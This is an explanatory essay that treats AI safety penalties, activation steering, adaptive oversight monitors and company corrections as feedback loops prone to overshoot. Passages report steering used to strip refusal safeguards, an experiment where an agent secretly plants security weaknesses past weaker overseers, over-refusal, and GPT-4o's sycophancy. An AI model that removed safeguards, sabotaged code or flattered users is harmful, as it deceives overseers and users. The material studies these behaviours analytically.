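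Some harms cannot be reversed. An engineer might accept a large first swing in an engine's speed if damping soon settled it, but later correction does not help if an AI's first error releases stolen data or helps someone build a weapon. Anthropic's risk report therefore assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. The comparison with a governor is weakest for irreversible threats, where lag matters most, because a governor can correct an error only after it occurs. A monitor has to block the action before it takes effect, and a latched stop may be safer than a loop that releases itself.

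## Do safety penalties overshoot while a model is being trained?

In a simulator, researchers can let an AI system break a safety limit without hurting anyone and record the result. They have found that a penalty that adjusts itself during training often overshoots, and the measured level of unsafe behaviour swings above and below its limit. Several methods make these swings smaller.

### A price on unsafe behaviour

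In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and changes its behaviour to earn more. *Constrained* reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe events such as collisions. The agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost under a limit, *d*.

A common method turns these two aims into one by putting a price on the cost. The agent then tries to maximise

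reward − λ × (cost − *d*)

The price, λ, is what mathematicians call a *Lagrange multiplier*. At a price of 0 the agent ignores the cost, and at a very high price it avoids every hazard and neglects its task. Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the training program searches for it. After each round of training, it measures the average cost and sets

new λ = old λ + *K*ᵢ × (cost − *d*)

but never lets λ fall below zero. The price therefore rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while the cost is under it. *K*ᵢ is the gain of this loop.

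The penalty depends on the sum of past errors, so this is integral action. An invented example shows the weakness. Suppose the limit is 10 collisions per run. Each round, the agent's search for reward adds 4 collisions and each unit of penalty removes 1, so a penalty of 4 would hold the number of collisions steady. The first pair of columns in the table uses the rule above with a gain of 0.5. In the second pair, the penalty also includes half of the current excess over the limit.

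| Round | Cost, past errors only | Price | Cost, past and present errors | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 7.5 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 8.3 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 9 | 4 |
| 7 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 9 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 7.1 | 0 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 11.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 4 |

When the penalty is set from past errors only, it passes 4 in round 3, and unsafe behavior starts to fall. Unsafe behavior is still over the limit, though, so the penalty keeps rising, and by round 5 it is more than twice as high as it needs to be. Unsafe behavior then drops far below the limit. The penalty comes down slowly because the earlier errors are still part of its total, and by the time it reaches zero, unsafe behavior is rising again. The lag comes from the accumulation itself, since the measurements in this example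 are never out of date.

Adding the present error helps because that part of the penalty disappears as soon as the cost returns to its limit. In this example, each round multiplies the size of the swings by √(1 − *K*ₚ), where *K*ₚ is the weight on the present error. This factor is about 0.71 when *K*ₚ is 0.5, but it is 1 when *K*ₚ is zero, so the swings stay the same size.

### The PID remedy

The full version of this remedy comes from Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They recognised the usual price rule as an integral controller and added the two missing terms of PID control:

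λ = *K*ₚ × (cost − *d*) + *K*ᵢ × (sum of past errors) + *K*ₔ × (latest rise in cost)

Neither the penalty weight nor the sum may fall below zero. The last term counts only increases in the cost, so it resists them without hindering decreases. Like an inertia governor, it can also act early, before the cost reaches the limit.

Their analysis shows where the damping comes from. If the agent had only one adjustable setting, *x*, and *g* were the excess cost, the ordinary rule would make *x* obey

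*x*″ + *A* *x*′ + α *g* *g*ₓ = 0

Here *x*′ is how fast the setting changes, *x*″ is its acceleration, *g*ₓ is how strongly the setting affects the cost, and α is the integral gain. This is the equation of a swinging object, with *A* as the damping. *A* depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost with respect to the setting, so only some training problems damp themselves. A proportional term of strength β changes the damping to *A* + β*g*ₓ², which can only add damping because a square is never negative. In Jenkin's governor, friction acting directly on the shaft had the equivalent effect.

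Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move around an arena for 1,000 steps at a time. The robots range from a simple point to Doggo, a four-legged machine with 12 joints. They earn reward by reaching goals or pressing buttons, and touching hazards, which often lie in the way, adds to their cost. With the ordinary rule, the cost oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the environments. In one of the harder button tasks, adding a proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested, from 50 to 200. The paper plots the swings but doesn't give their sizes as numbers.

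In the experiments, raising *K*ᵢ to make the penalty react faster made the cost swings smaller and shorter until they disappeared. An initial increase in gain has a similar effect in the invented example. Doubling it to 1 lowers the highest cost from 16 to 14 and shortens the cycle from about nine rounds to six. As with Trinks's relay governors, a faster correction can reduce overshoot.

At a *K*ᵢ of 0.1, most of the cost swings went away, but the agent earned less reward. The penalty weight jumped between its extremes, pushing the agent alternately towards its task and away from every hazard. Someone who watched only the cost would have missed these swings. At a *K*ᵢ of 0.001 with a proportional term, most of the cost swings also went away, but the penalty weight stayed fairly steady and the agent could keep learning its task in every round. Over a wide range of gains, the proportional term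 reduced violations while the reward stayed relatively high.

The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the tests that used it, and made the cost approach its limit more slowly. Measured costs are noisy, and a random jump can look like a rapid rise. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed the measurements and compared each cost with one from 15 rounds earlier, but this loses some of the quick response that makes a derivative term useful.

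The effective gain also depends on the units of reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the same penalty weight has only a tenth of its former influence, as though all three settings had been divided by ten. The balance can also shift during training as the agent's rewards grow, and this is harder to see than a changed lever on a steam governor. Stooke and colleagues corrected for the problem by rescaling the safety cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. Training then went almost identically across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

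### A moving target

Later comparisons were less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022), which presents a competing method, found no significant difference between PID and the ordinary rule, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, the average safety cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 with the ordinary rule. But the worst one per cent of runs had costs above 83 with PID, compared with above 64 with the ordinary rule.

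In January 2026, Mingxu Zhang, Huicheng Zhang and colleagues proposed a replacement based on Active Disturbance Rejection Control (ADRC) in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. This engineering method treats everything unknown about a system as a single "disturbance", estimates it from measurements and cancels it. In training, the disturbance includes random variation in the measured cost and the effects of the agent's own changing behaviour.

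The method makes two changes to the loop. The first is a temporary set point, a target that starts at the agent's current safety cost and falls to the limit without oscillating. An untrained agent usually starts far over the limit, and a controller that tries to close the whole gap at once raises the penalty abruptly and overshoots. If the cost starts at a steady 65, the limit is 25 and the target tightens at a rate of 0.1 a round, the target is about 41 after 20 rounds and 27 after 50. The moving target deliberately permits some early violations, which is acceptable in a simulator but might not be elsewhere.

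The second change is the *observer*, which estimates the disturbance. In the paper's simplified model of training, an observer ten times as fast as the disturbance misses only about a tenth of it. The new price rule is again PID, with errors measured from the temporary target and a small extra term for the target's acceleration. A faster observer raises all three gains together. The training program estimates how fast the observer must be from how the cost has been changing, so the designer has less to tune by hand.

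Mingxu Zhang and colleagues compared the ordinary rule, PID and ADRC on 12 tasks, using four learning algorithms and a cost limit of 25. The table gives the share of training runs that broke the limit in four of the tasks, all with PPO, a widely used algorithm.

| Task | Ordinary rule | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car pressing buttons | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| Car driving in a circle | 47% | 53% | 21% |
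| Racing car reaching a goal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| Racing car pushing a box | 58% | 71% | 47% |

PID did better than the ordinary rule in two of these tasks and worse in the other two. Each figure is an average over five repetitions whose results typically differed by 13 to 25 percentage points, so the gaps between PID and the ordinary rule could easily be due to chance. ADRC's advantage is larger and appears in all four tasks, but an agent that breaks its limit in half of its training runs is still poorly controlled.

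The paper's headline reductions, 74 per cent in the violation rate and 67 per cent in the average cost, come from its best cases. With another learning algorithm, DDPG, the racing car on the button task broke the limit in 76 per cent of runs under the ordinary rule, 88 per cent under PID and 85 per cent under ADRC. The ordinary car on that task broke it in about 99 per cent of runs under all three.

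The researchers removed the changes one at a time on the racing car's goal task to see which mattered. The violation rate was 33 per cent with the full method, 54 per cent without the automatically set observer and 65 per cent without the gliding target, compared with 79 per cent for PID. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from requiring the correction gradually.

A violation rate is also an imperfect measure of hunting, because an agent can break its limit less often by staying further below it. On a task with a simulated one-legged hopper, using the learning algorithm TRPO, the violation rate was 39 per cent under PID and 1 per cent under ADRC. The average cost fell to 12, less than half the limit used in the main tests, and the reward fell by a quarter. Some of that improvement probably came from extra caution rather than better damping. On a swimming task with the same algorithm,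 though, the violation rate fell from 35 to 11 per cent while the reward rose by more than a quarter, so greater safety does not always reduce reward.

### A separate price for every situation

A single penalty weight applies to every situation, so it can make an agent too cautious on open ground and still not cautious enough beside an obstacle. Some researchers therefore train a neural network to set a separate weight for each situation, but this makes the oscillations worse. When the network raises the weight beside an obstacle, it tends to raise it in safe places nearby as well. As the agent's behavior changes, it also encounters some hazards less often, and the network may lose the weights it had learned for them.

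Jiaming Zhang, Yujie Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, published a method for steadying such networks in May. If *F* is the excess cost in some situation, the usual penalty is λ*F*. They add a second penalty, ½ρ*F*², which grows with the square of the excess. The pressure on the agent to reduce *F* is then

λ + ρ*F*

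The first part is the stored Lagrange multiplier. The second responds to the present excess and disappears with it, so it acts like the proportional term in PID. Stooke and colleagues had already noted that this older kind of penalty, the *augmented Lagrangian*, has a similar damping effect. The second part affects the agent at once, so the stored multiplier can safely change slowly. In the experiments, the training program updated the multiplier network only once for every 200 agent updates. It also raised ρ by one per cent whenever the violations were too large, up to a fixed maximum.

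The other change is in how the network learns. The usual method adjusts the network's internal settings to raise or lower the penalty, but the same adjustment can change the penalty a lot in one situation and hardly at all in another. Jiaming Zhang and colleagues instead calculate the new penalty for each situation and train the network to match it. In control terms, this calculation sets the size of each correction, so the gain no longer varies between situations as it did under the older method.

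The researchers tested the method on eight simulated tasks against seven others, including the ordinary rule, PID and an earlier augmented method. The ordinary rule oscillated strongly, both with a single penalty weight and with a network that set the weight. PID and the earlier augmented method partly reduced the oscillations but often lowered reward. The new method had the best overall balance of reward and safety, and its results varied less between tasks. When the researchers kept the squared penalty but trained the network in the usual way, the oscillations increased again, so the squared penalty alone was not enough. The results are reported as curves and normalised averages, so it is hard to say how much smaller the swings became.

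The paper also proves that the penalty weights converge, but only if the network can match its targets exactly and the reward and cost functions have simple bowl-like shapes. Neither condition holds for real neural networks, so the evidence for stability comes mainly from the experiments.

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (February 2026) also adds a squared penalty, for agents that produce actions by gradually refining random noise. It reports that earlier methods that learn from stored experience often oscillated, while its own method met the safety limit on every task. All three 2026 methods thus make the agent respond to the present error as well as the accumulated one, which was also the essential step in 2020.

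### Penalties for language models

The same kind of penalty can control a language model's training. Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score new answers, and the language model trains to earn high scores. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and safety, which can conflict.

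Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024) uses separate models to score how helpful and how harmful an answer is. The language model is trained to maximize the helpfulness score while keeping its average harm score below a limit, and a Lagrange multiplier adjusts the penalty for harm during training. This is the same loop as the robots', so in principle it can hunt in the same way.

There is little direct evidence that safety penalties overshoot during training. In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that a badly chosen learning rate for the multiplier causes "severe oscillation" when fine-tuning a language model. However, they used GPT-2, a small, old model, and the constraint limited gibberish rather than harmful output.

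Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, blame the moving multiplier for unstable training and remove it. In their method, CS-RLHF, the language model maximises

helpfulness − λ × (harm over the limit)

where λ never changes and the penalty is zero whenever the average harm is within the limit. They prove that a large enough λ keeps the excess small. The reasoning is simple if helpfulness scores lie between 0 and some maximum, *R*. Breaking the limit can gain the model at most *R* in helpfulness, so it is never worth paying a penalty greater than *R*, and the excess cannot be more than *R*/λ. With a maximum score of 10 and a λ of 100, the average harm can exceed its limit by at most 0.1.

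This guarantee is weaker than the word "certifiable" suggests. It assumes that training finds the best possible model, and it limits only the average harm across many answers, so a single answer may still be very harmful. In practice, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by trial, without using the maximum score that the proof requires.

A fixed λ cannot build up over time, so the slow cycle in the first table cannot occur. But the penalty still switches on when the average harm crosses the limit and off when it comes back, like a heater with a single threshold. In the collision example, a fixed λ of 8 would send the average harm from 10 to 14 and back every two rounds. Smaller training steps would shrink these swings, and so would a penalty that grew gradually as the harm rose above the limit.

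The finished CS-RLHF model seems safer than the Safe RLHF one. People compared both models' answers to 1,172 prompts and judged the CS-RLHF answer less harmful in 677 cases, the Safe RLHF answer less harmful in 455, and the two equal in 40. They also preferred CS-RLHF for helpfulness, by 602 to 503. However, Pandit and colleagues replaced both the moving multiplier and the model that scores harm, so this comparison cannot show how much either change contributed.

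The new harm scorer may have mattered more. When both scorers judged the same 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF, the old one rated only 94 safe. The new one rated 786 safe, and human reviewers agreed on 714 of those. The old scorer tended to react to alarming words, and gave a high harm score to an answer that refused to help with a crime and called it "dangerous and unethical". With a scorer like that, measured harm can stay over the limit even when the answers are harmless, so an integral rule would keep raising the penalty and make the model persistently too cautious.

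Tests of *over-refusal*, the habit of refusing harmless requests, usually can't detect hunting either. Pandit and colleagues used XSTest, whose 450 prompts mix harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming. Human reviewers judged that Safe RLHF handled 400 of them correctly and CS-RLHF 416, but these scores describe each model only at the end of training. To detect hunting, a developer would have to repeat the test on copies saved at regular intervals during training and record the penalty weight alongside each score. When a model refuses too much at the end, a developer can't tell from a single score whether training stopped while the penalty weight was near a peak or the harm scorer was bad all along.

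## Do automatic corrections to a running model overshoot?

A developer can also correct a model after training, while it is working on a task. These corrections act within seconds, but a correction that builds up from past errors can overshoot even with so little lag. Researchers have measured overshoot from one layer to the next inside language models, but in robots they expected oscillation and did not measure it. For monitors that adjust their own strictness, the best-known guarantee applies to an average, which can be right even while the monitor hunts between too strict and too lenient.

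### Layers as moments in time

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer receives a long list of numbers, the *activations*, and turns it into a new list for the next layer. *Activation steering*, or steering for short, changes the activations by adding to them. To find out what to add, researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as toxic and harmless text, and average the activations for each set at every layer. The difference between the two averages is the *steering vector*, *r*.

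Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the layers as successive moments in time. The set point at layer *k* is the average activation for the desired behaviour, and *r*(*k*) is the error that remains there. Three earlier methods, Activation Addition, Directional Ablation and Mean-AcT, base each correction only on the error at the current layer, so the paper classes them as proportional control. Its own method, PID steering, uses the correction

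*u*(*k*) = *K*ₚ *r*(*k*) + *K*ᵢ [*r*(0) + … + *r*(*k* − 1)] + *K*ₔ [*r*(*k*) − *r*(*k* − 1)]

These are the proportional, integral and derivative terms of PID control, with earlier layers in place of earlier moments.

The resemblance to a governor is looser than the formula suggests. Activation Addition measures errors in an unsteered model, so its correction at one layer does not account for corrections at earlier layers. In *sequential* steering, researchers correct one layer, measure the error left at the next, and then choose the next correction. This is feedback, but it happens in advance, on training prompts. When a user asks a new question, the program adds these precomputed vectors without checking whether they suit that question.

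### Lasting error and overshoot

Prompts respond differently to each layer, which disturbs the average error. Nguyen and colleagues approximate the result as

next error = *A* × (error − *u*) + *w*

where *A* is how strongly a layer passes on a small change and *w* is the disturbance. In an invented example with one direction of steering, *A* is 1, every layer adds a disturbance of 1, and the error starts at 8. The gains are 1 for the proportional term, 0.25 for the integral term and 0.1 for the derivative term.

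| Layer | Proportional only | Proportional and integral | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.25 | −1.12 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | −1.09 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.69 | −0.90 |
| 7 | 1 | −0.44 | −0.64 |
| 8 | 1 | −0.27 | −0.42 |

Proportional steering removes all of the error at each layer, but the layer then adds a new error of 1. This lasting error is the counterpart of droop in a governor. The integral term can cancel it but overshoots, as the accumulated penalty does in training. The derivative term lowers the peak of the overshoot from 1.25 to 1.12, though the error then takes longer to fade. A derivative gain of 0.3 is too strong and raises the peak to 1.35, higher than with no derivative term.

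The paper proves that proportional steering leaves a lasting error whenever the disturbance settles at a value other than zero. It also sets out to prove that adding the integral term gives a stable loop if

*q* + *Mh* < 1

Here *q* is the largest fraction of the error that remains after a layer under proportional steering, *M* is the most that any layer amplifies a change, and *h* is the integral gain. The integral term would then cancel the steady part of the disturbance that lies in a direction steering can reach. However, the proof has a sign error. With the sign corrected, its upper limit on the error grows from layer to layer, so it gives no guarantee. The condition is correct for one direction and identical layers, as in the table, but the layers of a real model differ.

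A further theorem states that the first overshoot is no larger with PID than without the derivative term. The proof assumes that the derivative gain is small enough for the error to fall steadily until the peak. It also assumes that both controllers start from the same state just before that peak, although they would have reached different states by then. The theorem does not cover later swings.

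Nguyen and colleagues observed overshoot in experiments that tracked how much of the original error remained at each layer of an untrained 150-layer network and of Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba. With proportional steering, the error levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term made it fall well below zero before coming back, and adding the derivative term made this dip much shallower. The paper plots the curves but gives no figures for the size of the overshoot. The swings take place within a single pass through the model, so they cannot go on for long, but they matter if the error is still on the wrong side of zero at the last layer.

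### Does less overshoot mean better behaviour?

Nguyen and colleagues tested steering against toxic language by giving 1,000 prompts to Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion) and classifying the answers with a separate program. The table shows the percentage of answers classified as toxic, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 | 5.80 |
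| Activation Addition | 3.96 | 5.57 |
| AURA | 2.12 | 1.90 |
| CAA | 1.20 | 1.82 |
| ITI-C | 0.74 | 1.60 |
| Mean-AcT | 1.12 | 1.78 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.95 | 1.87 |
| Linear-AcT, sequential | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| Mean-AcT, sequential | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| PID steering | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Sequential Mean-AcT is the fairest comparison, because PID steering is the same method with two more terms. PID steering did better on both models, but by no more than about the usual variation between runs. It also lowered Gemma 2's score on a general knowledge exam from 53.1 to 51.3 per cent, the lowest of any method.

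The paper also used steering for the opposite purpose, to remove a safeguard by making models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. On seven ordinary models, PID succeeded more often than the plain difference between averages, by 0.3 to 5.8 percentage points. On a version of Gemma 2 given extra training to keep refusing, PID succeeded in 35 per cent of attempts, compared with 12 per cent for the plain difference and 23 per cent for the best other method.

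None of these scores shows that damping caused the improvement. The closest evidence comes from a larger Gemma 2 model, where adding a derivative gain of 0.01 raised the success rate from 76.6 to 78.5 per cent. The integral gain was near the value at which the system should settle fastest. Nguyen and colleagues infer that overshoot had been harmful, but this test scored only the answers and did not measure overshoot.

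### Feedback while a model writes

A method published in November 2026 measures the model during use. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, check at each token (a word or part of a word) how closely the activations match the desired behaviour. The push always has the same size, and feedback sets the probability of applying it:

probability = *p*₀ + *κ*ₚ × present error + *κ*ᵢ × average recent error

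The average gives less and less weight to older errors, so this integral term is "leaky". It reduces the lasting error without removing it. In the paper's simplified model, that error is

*N* / (1 − φ + *g*(*κ*ₚ + *κ*ᵢ))

where φ is the fraction of the alignment that carries over from one token to the next, *g* is the effect of one push, and *N* depends on the target and the model but not on *κ*ₚ or *κ*ᵢ. If φ is 0.5, *g* is 1 and *κ*ₚ is 0.2, raising *κ*ᵢ from 0 to 0.3 cuts the lasting error by 30 per cent. Maxwell's equation for droop has the same form, with the gain in the denominator.

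Eshraghi and colleagues warn that loops that automatically correct a running model "can oscillate or drift", and they derive a range of gains that keeps their own loop stable. Within that range, any swings fade instead of growing or persisting, but this is guaranteed only in a linear approximation of the model. In tests, their method changed behaviour more than other methods that steered the same share of tokens, and it produced more fluent text.

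### Feedback while a robot moves

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the movements of a robot arm. Developers can make the arm move higher or faster by increasing the activity of units in the model associated with motion. In one simulated task, a constant increase made the arm lift a mug so high that the mug hit the top of the microwave it was meant to go into.

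Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, replaced the constant with a PID controller. At every step, it compares the arm's actual height or speed with a target and resets the activity of ten units to

4 × error + 0.5 × sum of past errors + 1 × latest change in error

within limits of 0 and 20. Each step takes about a fifth of a second. The loop really does measure the result of its last correction, as a governor does.

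On four groups of simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 71 per cent of the time without steering. Steering at the strongest constant setting cut this to 27 per cent for height and 2 per cent for speed. With the PID controller, the success rate was 71 per cent for height and 72.5 per cent for speed. A second controller, trained by reinforcement learning to balance steering against finishing the task, reached 74 per cent for height and 76 per cent for speed.

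The PID controller hardly steered the arm, even though these figures look like a success for feedback. The arm's average speed was 14.2 cm per second without steering and 14.3 with it, against a target of 30. The average height did not change by more than half a centimetre in any of the four groups. On another set of tasks, the controller raised the speed from 16.9 to 18.9 cm per second, while success rose from 40 to 46 per cent.

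Babu and colleagues identify oscillation as a fault of constant steering and include the derivative term to suppress it. However, they measure height, speed and task success, not oscillation. Their targets also make overshoot harder to test. Both were above anything the unsteered arm reached, and the controller barely moved the arm closer, so it never reached a target and could not oscillate around one.

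### A monitor that adjusts its own strictness

Other corrections leave the model's activations alone and restrict what it may do. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let an AI agent propose several actions, one of which is a safe fallback such as doing nothing. The agent gives each action *a* a score for usefulness, *U*. Several weaker AI overseers also score each action, and the penalty Δ adds up how far their scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback. The program then chooses the action with the highest value of

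*U* − λΔ

where λ is the strictness. If the agent rates a thorough repair at 0.9 and the fallback at 0.3, and the repair has a penalty of 1.5, the program chooses the repair while λ is below 0.4 and the fallback from 0.4 upwards.

After each action, the program learns its loss, ℓ, a number from 0 (harmless) to 1. It then sets

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

where α is the target for the average loss and η is the step size. With a target of 0.10 and a step size of 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.27 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.03. This is the same integral rule that often made safety costs oscillate in training.

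The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If λ starts at λ₀, then after *t* + 1 rounds

average loss = α + (λ now − λ₀) / (η(*t* + 1))

Above some level, λ̄, the program always chooses the fallback, which does no harm, so λ stops rising. It can pass λ̄ by at most one step. Therefore

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (*t* + 1)

The second part shrinks as the rounds go by. This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an opponent has chosen.

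If the program learns each loss up to *D* rounds late, λ can climb further before the good news arrives, and the bound becomes

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + *D* + 1) / (*t* + 1)

Delay therefore adds only *D*/(*t* + 1) to the bound. Suppose λ̄ is 0.9, λ₀ is 0, η is 0.3 and the target is 10 per cent. If results arrive immediately, the bound is 14 per cent after 100 rounds and 10.4 per cent after 1,000. If they arrive 20 rounds late, it is 34 per cent after 100 rounds and 12.4 per cent after 1,000.

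Errors in the reported losses matter more if they are all in the same direction. Random errors that cancel out add a term that also shrinks with time, but a judge that always understates the loss by 0.05 can leave the true average loss 0.05 above the target permanently.

### A steady average can hide hunting

A system can meet a target for average harm while swinging between extremes, so the delay bound does not prove that late evidence does little damage. If a system alternates weekly between causing harm in 0 per cent and 20 per cent of its actions, it averages 10 per cent and meets a 10 per cent target.

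The update rule can produce such swings by itself. In a hypothetical example, the agent always takes a harmful action when λ is below 1 and always takes the fallback otherwise. The target is again 10 per cent and the step size 0.3. After the starting period, the loop repeats the following cycle.

| | Results known at once | Results nine rounds late |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions in a row | 1 | 11 |
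| Harmless actions that follow | 9 | 99 |
| Range of λ | About 1.0 to 1.3 | About 0.7 to 3.7 |
| Average loss | 10% | 10% |

When results arrive late, λ falls below 1 and nine rounds pass before the first harmful action affects it. λ takes two more rounds to rise back above 1. By then there have been eleven harmful actions, most of them still unreported. Each report raises λ by 0.27 when it arrives, and together they push λ far above the level needed. It then takes 90 rounds to come down. The average is exactly on target in both columns.

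A larger step size improves the start-up part of the bound but widens the swings in λ, which the bound does not limit. Starting from zero with immediate results, λ reaches 1 after 4 harmful actions when the step size is 0.3 and after 38 when it is 0.03. A smaller step narrows the swings, but in this all-or-nothing case the agent still takes eleven harmful actions in a row, because its choice depends only on whether λ is above or below 1.

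Smaller steps help more if the rate of harm falls gradually as λ rises. The gain is then η times the fall in the rate per unit of λ. If the evidence is one step old, the limits calculated earlier for delayed corrections apply to this gain. The average bound holds even if the gain is too high for the loop to settle.

An average also lets a safe period offset later harm. As printed, the rule has no lower limit on λ. If λ starts at zero, 300 harmless rounds lower it to −9, and it then takes 34 harmful actions to make it positive again. While λ is negative, the formula favours actions that the overseers score differently from the fallback. Overman and Bayati avoid this in their programming experiment by keeping λ at or above zero.

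### What the monitor's experiments recorded

That experiment used 300 real software faults from a benchmark called SWE-bench Lite. For each fault, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three repairs, with a large, a medium and a small amount of work. The smallest repair was the fallback. Half the time, at random, the agent had secret instructions to plant a security weakness in the most thorough repair. Ten overseers, each a smaller Claude model, saw the repair and four random files and scored the repair for anything suspicious.

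| Target rate | Repairs with a planted weakness | Faults solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The averages followed their targets closely, but the program received immediate feedback on whether each chosen repair contained a weakness, while a real company might not find out for months. The delay bound is a theoretical result that none of the experiments tested.

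The best evidence on stability comes from a version in which the chance of sabotage jumped from 20 to 80 per cent after 100 faults and dropped back after 200. With a 5 per cent target, the rate of planted weaknesses under the strictness rule was 6.7, 6.1 and 3.8 per cent in the three periods. A rival method, which refitted a voting threshold to the whole history each time, reached 18.2 per cent in the middle period because its old data slowed its response to the new risk. The strictness rule thus coped well with a sudden change when its evidence was fresh, but each figure is an average over 100 faults and would not show shorter swings.

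We would need the value of λ after every round to see whether the loop hunted, but Overman and Bayati do not report it. For a second experiment, on text adventure games that present the player with moral choices, they give the highest value λ reached in each run. In one game, with a target of 10 per cent and a step size of 0.1, this peak averaged 0.57, and the violation rate over 100 steps was 10.9 per cent.

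Those figures allow a rough estimate of λ's path. λ started at zero. If the violation rate is the average loss and λ followed the printed rule, the equation for the average loss gives a final value of about 100 × 0.1 × (0.109 − 0.10), or 0.09. So in a typical run the strictness rose above 0.5 and then fell most of the way back. With a 5 per cent target, the same calculation gives a peak of 0.82 and a final value near 0.12. The strictness clearly moved a long way while the average came out close to its target, but one rise and fall is not hunting, and the early part of the game may simply have offered more temptations.

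Developers sometimes want λ to move. In a third experiment, a simulated agent crossed a grid of cells where wildlife was plentiful in summer and sparse in winter, in a cycle of 50 steps. Under the self-adjusting rule, the agent harmed fewer animals in summer than it did under a fixed strictness (61 against 88) and explored more of the grid in winter. Its average violation rate also varied less between runs, by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.3, but that too compares averages. Here a swinging λ would mean the rule was following the seasons. If the reports of harm had come half a cycle late, the rule could have tightened in winter because of animals the agent had harmed in summer.

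## Have AI companies over-corrected after incidents?

When an AI model causes trouble in public use, the company decides how far to restrict it, and often loosens the restriction a few weeks or months later. The company may have planned to loosen it from the start, changed its mind about what the model should do, or given in to pressure from customers, so the change is not necessarily an admission that it had gone too far.

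### A test for overshoot

Calling a company's correction an overshoot requires measurements of the same quantity before and after it, such as the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. The correction must have moved that quantity past a target the company had already stated, and the company must then have reversed the correction because of that result.

In an invented example, a safeguard blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests, and an incident shows that it is too loose. The company decides that a stricter one may block up to 3 per cent. The new safeguard overshoots by blocking 8 per cent, and a month later the company loosens it for that reason. If the company had announced that it would accept 8 per cent for a month while it improved the safeguard, the same figures would have been part of a plan. If it had loosened the safeguard because it had decided to allow more kinds of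 request, it would have moved the set point.

Public pressure alone does not qualify either. Complaints can be useful evidence, because users are often the first to notice that a safeguard blocks too much, but the number of people who object doesn't show how many requests were blocked.

Even a clear overshoot would not amount to hunting, which takes repeated reversals in both directions.

### Too flattering, then too cold

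On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff monitored early use and by Sunday 27 April were sure that something was wrong, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

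That is quick for a company, but OpenAI had some evidence before the launch. A few expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead. None of its pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, as had the changes that made steam engines more prone to hunting. One change to the model rewarded it for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

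The rollback did not overshoot, because it restored a version whose behaviour OpenAI already knew. If anything overshot, it was the update, which moved the model too far towards what users liked. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and OpenAI reversed the update for that reason. The record therefore suggests overshoot in a product change, not in a safety intervention, though it lacks a measurement of the overshoot.

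OpenAI also promised to change the model's training and instructions to steer it away from flattery. GPT-5 followed on 7 August 2025, and many users found it cold. By the next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced that Plus subscribers could go back to GPT-4o. Gülen (2025) reported in *GPT-5 is now friendlier than before* that the company made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" a week later.

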